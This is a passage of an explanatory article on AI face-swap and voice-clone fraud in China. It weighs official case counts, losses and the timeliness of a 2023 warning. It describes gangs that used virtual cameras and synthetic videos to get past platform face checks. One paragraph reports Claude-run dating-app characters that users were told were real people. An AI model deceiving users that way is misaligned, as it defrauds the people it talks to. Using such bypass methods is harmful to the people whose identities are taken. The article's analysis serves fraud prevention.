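The officer on the police ministry's expert panel said this fraud was rare because gathering the pictures, voice recordings, stolen WeChat account and personal details needed to fool a single target was expensive, so the method did not suit fraudsters who approach thousands of people at once. In the longer version that Nanhai Today printed, the officer added that established types of fraud tend to break out in many places at the same time, and that nobody was yet committing AI fraud on that scale. The officer also said that some coverage had got details of typical cases wrong.

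This argument was sound for the Guo case, but some of the requirements were already becoming easier to meet or avoid. The fraudster who deceived Feng in Jinan asked him to add a new number instead of using a stolen WeChat account. The industry ministry, MIIT, told Xinhua that the technology needed less and less computing power and fewer samples, and could by then run on a mobile phone.

The police also did not say what period their count covered or how they decided that a case involved AI. By June 2023 journalists had described at least four cases that seem to fit: Guo's, the 48,000 yuan theft from Li and colleagues in Fuzhou, a 2022 case in Wenzhou, and one in Changzhou, Jiangsu province. In Changzhou, a fraudster posing as a classmate sent voice messages to a man surnamed Liu and then video-called him. Liu believed the caller was his classmate and lent him 6,000 yuan. If the police counted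 all four, the press had covered nearly half of the known cases in China, which would help explain why so few cases looked like a wave.

### What Hao Zhichao said

The same coverage quoted Hao Zhichao, the ISC official. According to Nanhai Today, he said AI needed laws to draw red lines and apply the brakes. He wanted rules for developing, distributing and using the technology, and guidance for providers that would be updated as the technology changed. The deep synthesis provisions had been in force for five months by then, but Hao did not mention them in the quoted remarks.

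It is less certain that Hao also said the public must learn that seeing is not proof. Yu attributed this remark to him on 28 June, but two weeks earlier Nanhai Today had attributed the same words to Xiong Hui, an AI researcher at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou). Yu's article also attributes another of Xiong's remarks to a China Mobile manager and doesn't mention Xiong. Most likely, someone shortened the text and attributed Xiong's words to the nearest remaining speaker. The remark about seeing does fit the ISC's own warning that any text, voice, image or video might be synthetic.

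### Face-swap fraud before 2023

The method was at least a year old when Guo's case became famous. In April 2022, Xinhua reported that a man surnamed Chen had gone to the police in Wenzhou, Zhejiang province, after a "good friend" cheated him of nearly 50,000 yuan. The fraudster had made a face swap using videos the real friend had posted on social media.

Xinhua also described cases in which criminals used fake faces to pass automated identity checks. In Quzhou, also in Zhejiang, a group got past the face check on the payment service Alipay, opened accounts with other people's details and made tens of thousands of yuan. The Hefei gang that police broke up in 2021 made moving faces for people who wanted to register phone cards under false identities. Most of its eight suspects had no regular work, and some had not finished secondary school. They taught themselves within a few months from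 tutorials they had bought. A seller offered Xinhua's reporter a full set of software and lessons for 400 yuan, or 800 yuan for the advanced version.

Experts had also given Xinhua's readers much the same advice in 2022, thirteen months before the ISC did. They told readers not to hand over their faces or fingerprints readily, not to share too many videos of themselves, and to verify a person's identity through several channels before transferring money. One difference is that the 2022 advice listed video among those channels.

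### Was the warning premature, alarmist or timely?

The argument that the ISC spoke too soon rests on how rare AI fraud was compared with other fraud. Chinese police solved 391,000 telecom and online fraud cases between January and November 2023, according to Xinhua's *China solves nearly 400,000 telecom, online fraud cases in 2023* (2024). Someone who read the ISC's warning that May was far more likely to encounter an ordinary fraud than one that used AI. Because public attention is limited, a warning about synthetic faces might have distracted people from more common frauds.

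Some of the claims in circulation were alarming. RADII's *AI Deepfakes Are On the Rise in China* reported a statement by Beijing's anti-fraud centre that certain new AI scams succeed nearly 100% of the time. To calculate that rate, the centre would have needed to know how many attempts failed, but people who hang up on a fake may never report it. The security company Qi'anxin, which sells protection against such threats, later put the growth of deepfake fraud in 2023 at 3,000%, as Qi Xin reported in *《2024人工智能安全报告》*. That percentage is hard to interpret without the starting number, because a rise from one case to 31 would also be 3,000%.

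AI fraud was already a leading topic on Weibo two days before the ISC issued its statement. In China Daily's paraphrase, the ISC said that criminal use was increasing, which can be true of something very rare, and did not claim that there was an outbreak. *人工智能犯罪与我国对策研究* (2025), a Chinese research paper on AI crime, gives some support for an increase. It dates the first cases seen by police to 2015 and describes a rise every year since. But that trend covers AI-assisted crime of all kinds, and the ISC's statement covered slander as well as fraud.

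Although the police and MIIT denied that there was an outbreak, they gave the best argument that the warning was timely. An anti-fraud officer told readers of Nanhai Today that AI fraud was not yet widespread but people had to guard against it early. An MIIT official said that AI could now produce a video of a specific person from a few pictures and sound clips, and write fraud scripts in bulk, so an outbreak of new AI crimes was becoming more likely.

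The ISC's main advice was also easy to follow. Phoning a friend before sending him money takes a minute, and it works just as well against a thief who has stolen the friend's account and types the messages by hand, without using a deepfake. On balance the warning was timely, though it would have been better if the ISC had also told people how rare the fraud was.

### The counts since June 2023

Officials gave the next figure only two months after "fewer than ten". On 10 August 2023, Sun Jinfeng, a senior official in the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau, said a special campaign against face-swapping fraud had solved 79 "relevant cases" and led to 515 arrests, according to Xinhua's *Chinese police arrest 515 suspects for deep-fake fraud* (2023).

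Real cases probably did not multiply eightfold in a summer. The June count covered frauds that use a copied face and voice to deceive someone, while Sun was discussing the misuse of technology to violate people's personal information. His total may include gangs like the one in Hefei, which sold synthetic faces to other criminals. The campaign averaged between six and seven arrests per case, which would fit gangs of that kind. It may also have led police to reclassify older cases.

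The most widely repeated recent figures are much higher. By September 2026 police had solved more than 300 face-swap fraud cases involving over 500 million yuan, and the largest involved 20 million yuan. AIX Caijing and Gao (2026), in *杀猪盘用上了AI，骗局开始批量生产*, both took these numbers from the Economic Observer, a Chinese business newspaper, which cited a notice from the police ministry that month. Meng repeated the number of cases and the total amount in November, crediting "media" that cited the ministry.

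None of these three articles gives the notice's title or quotes its text, and the original is hard to find. The ministry publicised ten typical cybercrime cases that September, as China News Service reported in *公安部公布打击整治网络违法犯罪10起典型案例* (2026), but it is unclear whether the figures came from that release. When Jiang Guoli, the head of the ministry's criminal investigation bureau, discussed AI crime in July 2026, he named impersonation of acquaintances and authority figures as one of its three main forms. He Liang's account of his remarks gives a case count only for another form, AI-generated rumours, with more than 170 cases in the first half of the year. The figure of 300 is therefore plausible but second-hand.

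Meng described the figure as a cumulative total but gave no starting date. If it includes the 79 cases from 2023, police solved a little over 220 more in the following three years, or roughly 70 a year. That rate would be fairly steady and would not suggest a sharp rise in this fraud. But the two figures may use different definitions, and a case can take years to solve.

### How much money, and how many victims?

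The cases averaged about 1.7 million yuan each (500 million yuan divided by 300 cases), but this is approximate because both numbers are minimums. The largest case involved nearly five times what Guo sent.

The average is far above most of the individual losses that journalists have described. Liu lost 6,000 yuan, Chen nearly 50,000 and the manager in Yinchuan 200,000. A few very large thefts could account for some of the difference, and a single police case can have many victims. In 2025, prosecutors in Shanghai's Minhang district handled a case in which a gang attracted people with AI-generated videos of beautiful women, then used forged medical records and identity papers to win their trust. Gao reported that 15 victims lost more than 1.71 million yuan in a year. That total is almost exactly the national average for a face-swap case, but it comes to about 114,000 yuan per victim.

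A count of face-swap cases also leaves out fraud that uses only a voice. In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court described a scheme run from abroad, in which an accomplice in China visited old people who lived alone and dialled a phone number for them. The person who answered used AI to sound like their grandson. Three victims lost 60,000 yuan in total. The accomplice's presence makes it harder for the victim to check the story.

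### A small share of all fraud

Police solved 258,000 telecom and online fraud cases in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China solves 258,000 telecom, online fraud cases in 2025* (2026). If all 300 face-swap cases had fallen in that year, they would have made up about 0.12% of those solved cases. Since the 300 probably accumulated over several years, the true share was almost certainly lower.

Solved cases undercount fraud, and they may be especially likely to miss face-swap fraud. A victim may never realise that the face was synthetic, and police may be unable to prove it if there is no recording of the call and the caller was abroad. Many attempts never become police cases. The man who had studied computing told AIX Caijing that after he posted about the woman who would not turn her head, a number of strangers wrote to him about similar approaches, and some of them had lost money. Face-swap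 fraud can also be overcounted, since a victim may blame AI when the impostor used a stolen account and an old recording.

The undercount would have to be enormous for this to be a leading form of fraud. Even if police had solved only one in ten face-swap cases and every other case, face-swap cases would make up only a little over 1% of the total.

Zhu Lei, deputy director of the ministry's criminal investigation bureau, said in June 2026 that telecom and online fraud cases overall had fallen year on year for eight months in a row, starting in October 2025. He still described the crime as frequent and persistent (Yang, 2026, *Telecom, online fraud cases continue to fall, but vigilance urged*). In 66% of cases, fraudsters first drew people in through online platforms, using methods such as posts, private messages or chat groups. Zhu also described little-known messaging apps, software that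 lets criminals control a victim's phone, and couriers who collect cash or gold. None of the methods in Yang's account involved a copied face or voice.

Face-swap fraud makes up too little of the total to affect it, so the method could be spreading even as fraud in general declines. Fraudsters also use AI in other ways. Gao described a report by the American AI company Anthropic on a Chinese studio that claimed users of its dating apps were talking to real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 characters run by Anthropic's Claude model talked to at least 25,000 users, who had to buy tokens to keep chatting. The studio hired real people for the video calls.

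### The Qingdao case

Police in Jiaozhou, part of the city of Qingdao, arrested 14 suspects across four provinces in the case of the Shandong gang that made videos of blinking faces, Xinhua reported in June 2026. They also seized 60 cloud servers and the 50,000 videos. Most of the suspects were in their twenties, and the youngest had just turned 18.

The gang ran virtual phones on its servers to register accounts in bulk on major social media and short-video platforms, and used a program called a virtual camera to get the videos past the face checks. It sold more than 80,000 accounts, many for 30 to 50 yuan each, and made over 600,000 yuan without calling any victims. Buyers wanted verified accounts because platforms give them more freedom to post, and used them to advertise foreign gambling and pornography sites.

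The ISC's advice to phone a friend before paying could not have helped the people whose faces the gang used, because nobody asked them for money. They may never learn that an account exists in their name. The advice to guard personal data would have helped only a little, since the gang bought records that had already leaked. The platforms were better placed to stop the gang. They could have checked that the picture came from a real camera and looked for thousands of registrations from the same servers. Experts told Xinhua that police and internet companies should develop detection methods together and warn each other about new attacks.

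Similar videos can also cause direct financial losses. In an example Guangming Net gave in September 2026, criminals used fake job offers to collect people's identity details, faces and voices, then got past the checks on financial platforms. Victims had their accounts emptied or owed money on loans they had never requested.
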